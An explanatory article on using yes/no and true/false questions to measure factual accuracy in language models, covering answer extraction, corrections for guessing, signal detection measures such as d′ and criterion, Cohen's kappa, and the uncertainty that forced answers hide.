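# Yes/No Questions as a Measure of Factual Accuracy in Large Language Models

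## What a yes/no test of factual accuracy is and why it is used

A yes/no test of factual accuracy is a list of questions, each with a known answer of "yes" or "no", that researchers give a language model to estimate how much it gets right about the world. A language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word or word piece that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to follow instructions. Most of these tests report a single number, the share of questions the model answered correctly. True/false tests do the same with statements. The term "yes/no format" covers both and means any prompt that allows only two answers of this kind.

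### One fact in five formats

Most simple facts fit several kinds of test. Starting from the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a researcher could write:

- a yes/no question: "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?"
- a true/false statement: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. True or false?"
- a two-option choice: "Which city is the capital of Australia, Canberra or Sydney?"
- a four-option question: the same, with Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as options A to D
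- an open question: "What is the capital of Australia?"

A yes/no question is a different task from a two-option choice, although both have two possible answers. In a two-option choice, the model sees both candidates and one of them is correct, so it only needs to rank Canberra above Sydney. A yes/no question gives the model one candidate, which it must judge against alternatives that the question doesn't name. Unlike open questions, yes/no questions also require false items. If every correct answer were yes, a model that always answered yes would get full marks, so the test must also include questions such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

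Yes/no questions and true/false statements differ only in grammar, but the choice between them may slightly affect a model's score. In *Towards Understanding Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both on 1,400 items. Accuracy was 43.3% with questions and 42.3% with statements, and macro F1, a measure that gives each answer class equal weight, was 2.3 points lower with statements. They concluded that questions draw out a model's knowledge better, though a one-point difference in accuracy on a sample of that size could easily be chance.

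### Two ways of reading an answer

The obvious way to get a model's answer is to let it write a reply and then look for "yes" or "no" in the text. This works with any model, and the written reply is what a chatbot user sees. But it needs a rule for finding the answer, because a model may write "Yes", or "Yes, although", or three paragraphs that end by rejecting the claim. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (fixed sets of test items, each with a scoring rule). Where the scoring relied on an exact match, they instructed the models to reply only in the required form. The answer is harder to find with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. On multiple-choice questions, *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found that different extraction rules took different answers from the same output,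 in one case from inside the working.

The alternative skips the writing. Once the model has processed the prompt, it has already assigned a probability to each possible next token (a word or word piece), so the evaluator can look up the values for "Yes" and "No" and record whichever is higher. Evaluators do this with log-probabilities, the logarithms of those probabilities, because an answer several tokens long has a probability that is a product, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how their widely used testing library does it. For a prompt *x* and an answer string *y* of *m* tokens,

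$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1}),$$

and the model's answer is the candidate string with the highest value. "Yes" and "No" are usually one token each. The sum then has a single term, and one pass through the model gives both numbers.

"Yes" with a space before it is a different token from "Yes" without one, so Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, add the probabilities of the two variants before comparing "Yes" with "No". Suppose a model gives "Yes" 0.30 without the space and 0.12 with it, and "No" 0.25 and 0.09. The totals are 0.42 and 0.34, so the recorded answer is yes. The remaining 0.24 of probability, which is on other words, is ignored. Some researchers keep the relative probability, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), which here is 0.55. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) uses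 it for questions of logic, not of fact.

Comparing first tokens assumes that the model gives its answer in its first word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this assumption can fail. The model may start with another word, such as "I", or its first token may look like an answer without being one. The paper's example of the second is a reply that starts with the article "A" and goes on to recommend option C. A yes/no equivalent is "No doubt about it, Canberra is the capital", which begins with "No" but means yes. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token readings with the text that instruction-trained models went on to write for multiple-choice questions, and found that the first token was a very poor guide to the text.

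A compromise for reasoning models is to let them finish reasoning before reading the log-probabilities of the answer. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) does this with the answer letters for two models, but searches the finished text of a third, whose output format left no clean place to read the log-probabilities. Evaluators often have to rely on the text because, as Biderman and colleagues point out, many companies that sell access to their models do not expose log-probabilities. With either method, a "yes" may reflect a bias toward the word itself or toward whichever option the prompt printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) aims to separate these effects for moral questions.

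Yes/no questions are different from binary grading, which scores an answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is not. The yes/no format limits the answers a model can give, whereas binary grading limits the scores an evaluator can record and can also be used with open questions. If a model is asked to name the capital of Australia, "Canberra" scores 1, while "Sydney" and "I'm not sure" both score 0. Some tests of open answers add a third grade for replies that decline to answer. Criticism of binary grading is therefore not necessarily criticism of yes/no questions, although a yes/no test that reports one accuracy figure is open to both.

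### The basic measures

Suppose a test has 200 statements and the model may decline to answer. The counts might look like this:

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Model abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statements | 96 | 18 | 6 | 120 |
| False statements | 32 | 40 | 8 | 80 |

- The base rate is the share of items whose correct answer is yes: 120 out of 200, or 60%. It describes the test and has nothing to do with the model.
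- The hit rate is the share of true items to which the model says yes: 96 out of 120, or 80%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of false items to which it says yes: 32 out of 80, or 40%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items it gets right: 96 plus 40 out of 200, or 68%.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on true items (80%) and accuracy on false items (40 out of 80, or 50%), which comes to 65%. The two kinds of item count equally, however many there are of each.
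- Abstention is declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Here the model does it on 14 items, or 7%.

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model's stated confidence were 80% on each of 100 answers and 70 were correct, it would be overconfident by ten percentage points on that group. A table of this kind cannot show calibration because it does not record confidence.

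Abstentions can be scored in different ways, and the choice can change how models rank. *Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2023) reports precision, the share of attempted items answered correctly, and recall, the share of all items answered correctly. (Elsewhere "precision" usually means the share of yes answers that are right.) In the table above, precision is 136 out of 186, or 73%, and recall is 68%. On one of the paper's true/false sets, ChatGPT and a smaller open model, FLAN-T5-XL, had similar precision, at 77.0% and 75.0%, but their recall was 56.3% and 20.2%. Dividing recall by precision gives the share of items each model attempted, about 73% for ChatGPT and 27% for FLAN-T5-XL. Luo and colleagues therefore rank models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 65.1 for ChatGPT and 31.8 for FLAN-T5-XL.

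### Why researchers use the format

Yes/no questions are used mainly because they are easy and inexpensive to score. A correct answer to an open question can be worded in many ways, and an automatic grader has to recognise all of them. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem of evaluation: the best tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the same models being tested. An evaluator can pay people to grade, which is slow and expensive, use another model as the judge and accept its mistakes, or restrict the possible answers until a simple comparison is enough. The yes/no format restricts them almost as far as possible. It also saves computation. As *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains, generating free text takes one model step per token, while scoring fixed candidates takes one step per candidate.

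Yes/no tests are also used because much of the material already comes as claims that are either true or false. A politician's statement about petrol prices, for example, can become a test item without anyone having to invent alternative answers. Hu and colleagues could take statements that journalists and earlier researchers had already checked and turn them into questions.

Yes/no items can also be produced in large numbers. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii). Luo and colleagues put each triple into a sentence template to make a true statement, then swapped in a wrong object to make a false one. This gave them nearly a quarter of a million items from four graphs. Bhatt and Ivanova built 6,600 yes/no questions from existing datasets, many of them in pairs that differ by a word or two, such as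 "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" and "Does a trolley bask in the sun?" Each such pair has one yes and one no answer, so the base rate is 50% without further balancing.

Another argument for the format is that people ask yes/no questions in real life, though this supports some tests better than others. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collected thousands of yes/no queries typed into Google by people who wanted to know the answer. It also reports that yes/no questions made up only about 1% of Natural Questions, an earlier collection of real Google queries, and that few yes/no questions ask about simple properties. Someone who wants Obama's year of birth asks when he was born, not whether it was in 1962. People seem to save yes/no questions for more complicated matters. BoolQ is therefore realistic, but real-world use does little to justify the template-built items, which test simple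 facts that people ask about in other ways. The argument is stronger in medicine. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) found about 760,000 biomedical articles with a question for a title, and more than half of those questions had a short answer of yes, no or maybe.

### The datasets that established it

The datasets below differ most in where their false items come from.

*FEVER*, short for Fact Extraction and VERification (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), used claims written by hand. Annotators wrote claims based on sentences from popular Wikipedia pages, then altered them by paraphrasing, negating, swapping in a similar or dissimilar entity or relation, or making them more general or more specific. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim other than by inserting "not", so the designers changed the interface to highlight the word and discourage its use. Annotators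 then labelled each claim without knowing which sentence it came from. The labels record whether Wikipedia supports a claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. Under the guidelines, a sentence calling Shakira Colombian did not refute "Shakira is Canadian", since a person can hold two citizenships. A system got credit for a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if it also found the right evidence. The best early system scored 31.9% under that rule and 50.9% without it.

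BoolQ's questions are search queries, so nobody wrote a false item. Clark and colleagues filtered the queries by their first word ("is", "did", "can" and so on), and annotators found a Wikipedia passage that answered each one and marked it yes or no. The mix of answers depends on which queries were collected. The expert-labelled part of PubMedQA is similar, and a "no" there means that the study behind the title reached a negative conclusion. Jin and colleagues also generated 211,300 training items by turning ordinary titles into questions and labelling them "no" only where the title contained a negation. Of these, 92.8% are "yes", which roughly reflects how seldom scientists put a negative finding in a title.

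Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) created the StrategyQA dataset, described in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, to collect questions that take several unstated steps to answer. The title question, for example, requires working out when Aristotle lived, when the laptop appeared, and which came first. They gave each question writer a Wikipedia term and a target answer, and adjusted how often they assigned each answer to keep yes and no roughly even. They discarded questions that were too easy for a panel of models. They concede that yes/no answers limit the output space, but accepted this to concentrate on the difficulty of the questions.

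Luo and colleagues make false statements mechanically, by replacing the correct object with an entity drawn at random. This takes no effort, but the result can be easy to reject. "Canberra" might be replaced with "Sydney", but it might also be replaced with a village in Peru. Pinocchio, the benchmark from Hu and colleagues, takes its false claims from FEVER and other fact-checking collections. Ten students rewrote claims from these sources as questions, so the benchmark contains both altered Wikipedia sentences and false claims that had spread online.

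| Dataset | Items | Share "yes" or true | Third answer | Text the model gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018) | 185,445 | 33% in the test set, 55% in the training set | Not enough information | None at first; the system searches Wikipedia |
| BoolQ (2019) | about 16,000 | 62% | None | A Wikipedia passage |
| PubMedQA (2019), expert-labelled | 1,000 | 55% | Maybe | The abstract without its conclusion |
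| StrategyQA (2021) | 2,780 | 46–47% | None | Tested both with and without retrieved passages |
| Luo and colleagues (2023), true/false items | 242,908 | 50% | Unknown | None in the main test |
| Pinocchio (2024) | 20,713 | 41% | Not sure enough | None |

Tests that offer a third answer are not strictly two-answer tests, and the third answer means something different in each. In the test by Luo and colleagues, "unknown" is an abstention, which is never correct and earns no point. In PubMedQA, "maybe" is a finding about the research. In Pinocchio, "not sure enough" is the correct answer to 3,608 questions, which are based on claims that the available evidence could not settle. The label comes from evidence that the model never sees, so a model that replies "not sure enough" out of ignorance gets credit on those questions and loses it on all the others.

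The last column matters as much for anyone interested in factual knowledge. A BoolQ score mostly measures reading comprehension, because the passage contains the information the model needs to answer. Only Pinocchio and the main test by Luo and colleagues rely on the model's memory throughout, though StrategyQA does so in one of its settings.

BoolQ and PubMedQA are still in regular use. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports BoolQ accuracy for a newly trained model, with no worked examples in the prompt. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also ran BoolQ but dropped it because accuracy fell among its small models as training computation increased, so the test could not be used to distinguish better models from worse ones. For PubMedQA, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes a leaderboard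 that uses 500 of the expert-labelled questions. Recent medical work often withholds the abstract from the model. *MedCite* (2025) does so on the grounds that real users seldom supply one, and *SEMA-RAG* (2026) does so to force the system to search the literature itself. Both call this version PubMedQA with an asterisk, and its scores are not comparable with those of models that were given the abstract.

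## The statistics of a two-answer score: guessing, base rates and answer preference

Flipping a coin gets about half of a balanced yes/no test right, so a model with 80% accuracy did not necessarily answer 80% of the questions from knowledge. Estimating how many it did requires an assumption about how it answers the rest.

### Correcting for guessing

The simplest assumption is that the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, half of its guesses will be right on average, and its accuracy *a* will be

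$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2a - 1.$$

If a model guesses at random whenever it can't answer from knowledge, an accuracy of 80% on yes/no questions implies that it answered 60% from knowledge and guessed the other 40%, getting half of those right. With *m* options, a blind guess is right one time in *m*, so the share answered from knowledge is *k* = (*ma* − 1)/(*m* − 1), where *a* is the accuracy. On a four-option test, 80% accuracy implies a share of about 73%. The gap between the formats widens as scores fall. An accuracy of 60% implies a share of about 47% with four options but only 20% with two.

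Examiners long ago worked out how to correct human test scores for guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, gives the usual formula, which subtracts *W*/(*C* − 1) from the number of right answers, where *W* is the number of wrong answers and *C* the number of choices. For true/false questions, this is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers. A model with 400 right and 100 wrong answers on 500 items gets a corrected score of 300, or 60%.

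Omitted items count as neither right nor wrong, so blind guessing does not change the corrected score on average. The model in the earlier 200-statement example, with 136 right answers, 50 wrong ones and 14 abstentions, has a corrected score of 136 − 50 = 86. Guessing on the 14 would add, on average, seven right answers and seven wrong ones, which would leave the corrected score at 86 but raise plain accuracy from 68% to 71.5%.

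If every model answers every item, though, the correction can't change how the models rank on a single test. As Frary points out, the corrected scores are then a linear transformation of the uncorrected ones, with a stretched scale and a different zero. The correction is still useful for interpreting a score or for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

It also makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of an accuracy measured on *n* independent items is

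$$\mathrm{SE}(a) = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}},$$

which for 80% on 500 items is 1.8 percentage points. Since *k* = 2*a* − 1, its standard error is twice as large, 3.6 points. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%, and the interval for the share known runs from about 53% to 67%. To know *k* as precisely as accuracy, the evaluator would need 2,000 items. With four options the multiplier is only 4/3, so the standard error would be 2.4 points. None of this makes it harder to tell two models apart on the same test, because the correction doubles the gap between them as well.

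### What the correction assumes

Few testing specialists believe that test-takers either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls this assumption "usually totally implausible". It can fail in two ways, which have opposite effects on the estimate.

A model may hold false beliefs. Suppose it knows a share *k* of the answers, is confidently wrong about a share *f*, and guesses the rest. Then

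$$a = k + \frac{1-k-f}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2a - 1 = k - f.$$

The corrected score is therefore the share of questions the model knows minus the share on which it holds a false belief. An accuracy of 80% could come from a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the other 40%, one that knows 70%, is misinformed on 10% and guesses 20%, or one that knows 80%, is misinformed on 20% and never guesses. In the last case, the uncorrected score correctly measures what the model knows. False beliefs can also push a score below what guessing would earn. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980), which analyses six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice tests, shows that misinformation always gives a lower expected score than complete ignorance. This matters for tests such as Pinocchio because a model may have learned some of the test's false claims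 from the web.

Partial knowledge has the opposite effect and makes the formula's estimate too high. If a model is right on 70% of the questions where it has only partial knowledge, an accuracy of 80% means that it firmly knew only a third of the answers (1/3 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8), not the 60% that the formula gives. Frary gives a similar example for multiple choice. Someone who rules out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions, and guesses among the other three, gains one and two-thirds points on average even after the correction. A yes/no question has no options to narrow down, but a model can still lean towards the right answer.

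A score corrected for guessing doesn't estimate how a model would do on open questions. Frary warns against reading it as a fill-in-the-blank score, because people often recognise an answer that they couldn't have produced. The size of this effect has to be measured in experiments, since no formula predicts it.

The correction is also valid only if half of all blind guesses are right. This is true on a balanced test whatever the model's guessing habits, but on an unbalanced test it depends on those habits. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a program that always prints "yes" would score 62%, and the correction would put the share of answers it knows at 24%.

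### Separating sensitivity from answer preference

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way of dealing with observers who lean towards one answer. It began as an account of tasks such as deciding whether a faint stimulus was present. Applied to factual statements, it assumes that each statement gives the model some evidence that it is true. True statements give more evidence on average, but some false statements give more than some true ones. The model says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called its criterion, which can move without any change in the evidence. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a study of human perception, explains that observers can adjust their criterion to the payoffs for different outcomes.

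The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows two bell-shaped normal curves of equal width, one for true statements and one for false. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion *c* is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. The hit rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F* are enough to calculate both:

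$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr).$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.9) = 1.28 and *z*(0.1) = −1.28. A *d′* of zero means the model can't tell true from false. The model leans towards no when *c* is positive and towards yes when *c* is negative.

Suppose model A says yes to 90% of true statements and 50% of false ones, while model B says yes to 50% of true statements and 10% of false ones. A is easily persuaded and B is hard to persuade. For a base rate *π*, accuracy is *πH* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *F*), which gives:

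| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 10% |
| *d′* | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| *c* | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Accuracy if 50% of items are true | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 80% of items are true | 82% | 58% |
| Accuracy if 20% of items are true | 58% | 82% |

The two models are equally good at telling true from false, and they score the same on a balanced test. If 80% of the items are true, A leads by 24 points, and if only 20% are true, B leads by the same margin. Even at BoolQ's 62%, A would score about 75% and B about 65%, a gap that most leaderboard readers would take for a real difference in ability.

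A's 82% is only two points higher than the 80% that a program that always prints "yes" would get on the same test. With a *d′* of 1.28, even the best threshold would give A only about 83%. When most of the statements in a test are true, the ability to recognise false ones can add little to a model's score.

The correction for guessing also goes wrong on the 80%-true test, where it puts the share known at 64% for A and 16% for B. The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (*H* − *F*) is a better measure because it is 40 points for both models at any base rate. If a model knows a share *k* of the true items and the same share of the false ones, and guesses the rest with any fixed preference for yes, then *H* − *F* equals *k*. It also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so balanced accuracy is the natural figure to correct for guessing.

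Models with the same *d′* can differ in balanced accuracy, however. A third model that says yes to about 74% of true statements and 26% of false ones also has a *d′* of 1.28, but its balanced accuracy is 74%, compared with 70% for A and B. Under the know-or-guess account, this model has more knowledge than A and B. Under signal detection theory, it has the same sensitivity but a better-placed threshold. Two-answer scores from a single prompt can't show which account is right, because they provide only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per model.

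With log-probabilities, an evaluator can score every statement by the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", and then try every possible threshold. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate across the thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for a model with no sensitivity, and it doesn't depend on the model's own threshold. In the equal-width version of the theory, a *d′* of 1.28 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.82. A model with the same evidence and no preference for either position should therefore be right about 82% of the time when it sees a true and a false statement side by side and has to pick the true one. On single statements, it could reach at most 74% on a balanced test.

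*d′* also has practical limits. If a model never says yes to a false statement, *z*(*F*) is minus infinity and *d′* has no finite value. A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a response to each count of yes answers and one to each total. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* applies it to human observers with no false alarms. With this correction, zero false alarms on 100 items becomes a rate of 0.5/101, and *z*(*F*) becomes −2.58. On 1,000 items it would be −3.29. For models that make almost no mistakes, part of the difference in *d′* may therefore come from test length. Sampling error also matters in the middle of the scale. On 500 balanced items, the standard error of model A's *d′* is about 0.13, so a gap of 0.2 between two models could easily be chance.

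### Cohen's kappa

Some researchers report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce. In a yes/no test the two sets are the model's answers and the answer key:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}, \qquad e = \pi q + (1-\pi)(1-q).$$

Here *a* is accuracy, *π* is the base rate and *q* is the share of all items to which the model says yes. The term *e* is the expected accuracy of a model that says yes equally often but without regard to the facts.

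On the test with 80% true items, model A says yes to 82% of all items, so *e* = 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.692 and kappa is 0.42. Model B says yes to 42%, so *e* is 0.452 and kappa is 0.23. A program that always prints "yes" has an *e* of 0.8, the same as its accuracy, so its kappa is correctly zero.

Setting *e* to 50% because there are two possible answers, and skipping this step, is correct only if exactly half of the items are true or the model says yes exactly half of the time. With *e* at 50%, kappa reduces to 2*a* − 1, which is the correction for guessing. A would get 0.64, B would get 0.16, and the program that always prints "yes" would get 0.60, far more than B, even though B, unlike the program, can tell true statements from false ones.

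Kappa depends on answer preference even when it is calculated properly. A and B both have a kappa of 0.40 on a balanced test, but on the unbalanced one A has 0.42 and B has 0.23. The numerator, *a* − *e*, equals 2*π*(1 − *π*)(*H* − *F*), which is 0.128 for both models on the unbalanced test. Their kappas differ because the denominator depends on how often each model says yes. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate and the share of yes answers. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate together are more useful, because a reader can calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy, *d′*, *c* and kappa from them. Some test designers instead ask a true and a false version of each fact and give credit only if the model gets both right, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

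### Does the theory fit language models?

Signal detection theory is useful only if sensitivity and criterion can vary separately. For example, a listener who earns more for each correct yes should say yes more often without hearing any better. This has to be tested in language models, and most of the evidence so far comes from tasks other than judging facts.

Pairs like A and B do exist. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how models decide whether to act. One of its tests, When2Call, tests whether a model can tell when to call an external tool and when to reply in some other way. Two open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma seldom called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most items, including many where it shouldn't have. Balanced accuracy alone doesn't show that gemma needs to call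 the tool more often and Phi less often.

Dong and colleagues also built a set of 1,880 yes/no questions about whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They shifted a model's criterion by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then made the shift permanent by training the model to imitate the altered version. On four models, this moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, which is good evidence that one can change without the other.

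Their results also show that the criterion, *c*, from an ordinary yes/no test mixes reluctance to accept a claim with a preference for a particular word. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 said yes less often than the evidence warranted. To find out why, they reversed some of the questions ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), so that "no" meant acting. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The other 12 were still cautious after correction for that preference. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from right/wrong labels also depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so a *c* of 0.3 on one test and 0.1 on another doesn't show that the model became bolder.

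Models can also move their criterion in response to the prompt. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-answer tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. When the prompt attached a high risk to one of the answers, all three models shifted their criterion in the appropriate direction.

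*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested the theory's central prediction more directly by telling models the base rate. The models judged whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, which required them to classify a given text rather than recall a fact. Laubrock used six open base models (trained only to predict text) and their post-trained versions (trained further as assistants). The texts were chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The prompt stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. If the theory holds, changing the stated percentage should shift the criterion but not *d′*.

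Changing the stated share of AI texts mainly affected the criterion, *c*, rather than *d′*. Raising the share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text at either share, so its criterion had no room to move. Averaged over all 72 comparisons, *c* changed by 1.19 and *d′* by 0.14, with no consistent direction in *d′*. The change in *d′* was still statistically reliable in 28 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the model used both answers at both shares, the change in the criterion was reliable in all 14 and the change in *d′* in only three.

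This is reasonable support for the theory as an approximation, but the task was a poor test of it. Many of the models were close to chance, and some were well below it, showing a stronger preference for "AI" on human texts than on AI texts. A change of 0.14 is not negligible when *d′* is near zero, and Laubrock therefore averages over both orders of the answer options and compares models only on identical prompts. Changing the order alone moved *c* by 0.78 on average.

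If the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal observer should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The base models raised theirs by between 0.18 and 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models raised theirs by between 3.67 and 10.93, up to about four times the ideal amount. If this carries over to factual questions, a remark in the prompt about how many statements are false could greatly change a chatbot's accuracy without changing its factual knowledge.

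Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, fits the theory less well. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, predicted that it would act like a change of payoffs and shift only the criterion. Cacioli asked three small open-weight models (two versions of Llama-3-8B and one of Mistral-7B) 8,000 trivia questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. The questions were open-ended, not yes/no. A "signal" was a trial on which the model's own answer was correct, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the words in that answer. Sensitivity in this study therefore means how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, not how well the model tells true statements from false ones.

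Between the lowest temperature and the highest, the criterion shifted as expected, but the prediction failed because the AUC also rose, by between 0.07 and 0.15 depending on the model and dataset. The models did not become more knowledgeable, and on one dataset the accuracy of the Llama base model fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Cacioli attributes the rise in AUC to higher temperatures spreading out the log-probabilities. Cacioli also notes that raising the temperature is not fully comparable to raising the payoff in a listening experiment, because a higher temperature can change the answer whose confidence the experimenter is measuring, while a bigger reward doesn't change the tone the listener hears.

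That objection is weaker for yes/no questions, because the statement being judged stays the same at any temperature. If the evaluator compares the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", temperature makes no difference, because it never changes which of the two words is more probable. If the evaluator samples a reply, a higher temperature brings the two probabilities closer together and makes the answers more random. The failed prediction is therefore weak evidence against using *d′* and *c* for true/false tests.

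The scoring in that experiment adds further doubt. A human check found that the automatic scorer marked 30.1% of correct answers as wrong. Cacioli argued that this lowered the estimates evenly. A second paper, Cacioli (2026), *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reuses the trials, adds a fourth model and reports that the errors were uneven. The scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models put the answer inside a longer sentence. With corrected labels and a different measure, the paper found that how well confidence indicated whether an answer was right changed little across temperatures for three of the four models.

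The two papers also bear on the assumption that both evidence curves have the same width. If the widths are equal, plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) at different thresholds gives a straight line with a slope of 1. The earlier paper found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions, which means the evidence varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The later paper, with corrected labels and different confidence bins, found slopes from 0.78 to 1.18, so the asymmetry varies with the model and may be in either direction.

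Unequal widths would undermine the usual *d′* for any test that records only yes and no. For example, a model with a slope of 0.8 might say yes to 84% of true statements and 50% of false ones, for a *d′* of about 1.0. If a new prompt made it more cautious, it might say yes to 49% and 10%. Its *d′* would rise to 1.26, although both pairs of rates lie on the same curve and the model discriminates no better than before. An evaluator cannot detect this from a single pair of rates and needs several thresholds, which require either log-probabilities or confidence ratings.

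Laubrock also ran a test much closer to an ordinary factual one, using true and false geographic statements and their negations, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here *d′* comes from the AUC of the "True" and "False" log-probabilities. On the negated statements, the base versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, said "False" almost every time. Half of the statements were true, so such answers would score about 50%, which would look like guessing. But *d′* was 0.80 for OLMo 2, which was somewhat more inclined to say "True" when the statement was true, and −0.88 for Apertus, which was more inclined to say it when the statement was false. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly in both models. After the first stage of further training, *d′* rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54 for Apertus, the highest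 value the test could register.

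## Why a forced answer conceals uncertainty

A yes or no answer shows whether the probability a model assigns to a statement is above or below 50%, but not how far from 50% it is. A model that assigns a 51% probability to Canberra being the capital of Australia answers yes and earns one point, and so does a model that assigns 99%. A model that assigns 49% answers no and earns nothing, although its probability is almost the same as the first model's.

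A longer test doesn't recover the information about confidence that forced answers hide. Suppose models C and D each answer 1,000 yes/no questions, and both are perfectly calibrated. C has 75% confidence in every answer. D has 100% confidence in half of its answers and 50% in the rest, which are guesses. Both should score about 75%. But anyone who could see D's confidence could rely completely on 500 of its answers, whereas all of C's answers are equally likely to be wrong.

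### What a wrong answer can mean

Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. A model might still say yes to "The city of Bissau is in Congo", either because it has never come across the name and is guessing or because it learned the error from its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large training collections contain many factual errors, which models can reproduce. A guessing model could honestly answer "I don't know" if allowed to, but permission to abstain wouldn't help with a misinformed model, which has no reason to withhold its answer.

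Other questions are ambiguous and have no single right answer. The answer to "Is Georgia on the Atlantic?" is yes for the US state and no for the country. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and a model that takes the question to be about mobiles. They leave such cases out of their theory, which defines an error by the prompt and the response alone.

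The right answer can also change. The answer to "Is Angela Merkel the chancellor of Germany?" was yes until December 2021 and has been no since. A model trained on older text may say yes, and the test will mark that answer as correct if nobody has updated the answer key. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists outdated training data as a cause of false answers separate from the way benchmarks are scored.

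A yes/no test records only yes or no, whether the answer is a guess, a falsehood learned in training, outdated, or a response to an ambiguous question. In the ambiguous case, whether the answer is right can depend on whether the model interprets the question as its author did. Asking the same question several times doesn't reliably separate these cases, because a model with a strong bias toward one answer may repeat it every time even if the answer doesn't reflect anything the model has learned about the subject.

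### Statements a model has no grounds to judge

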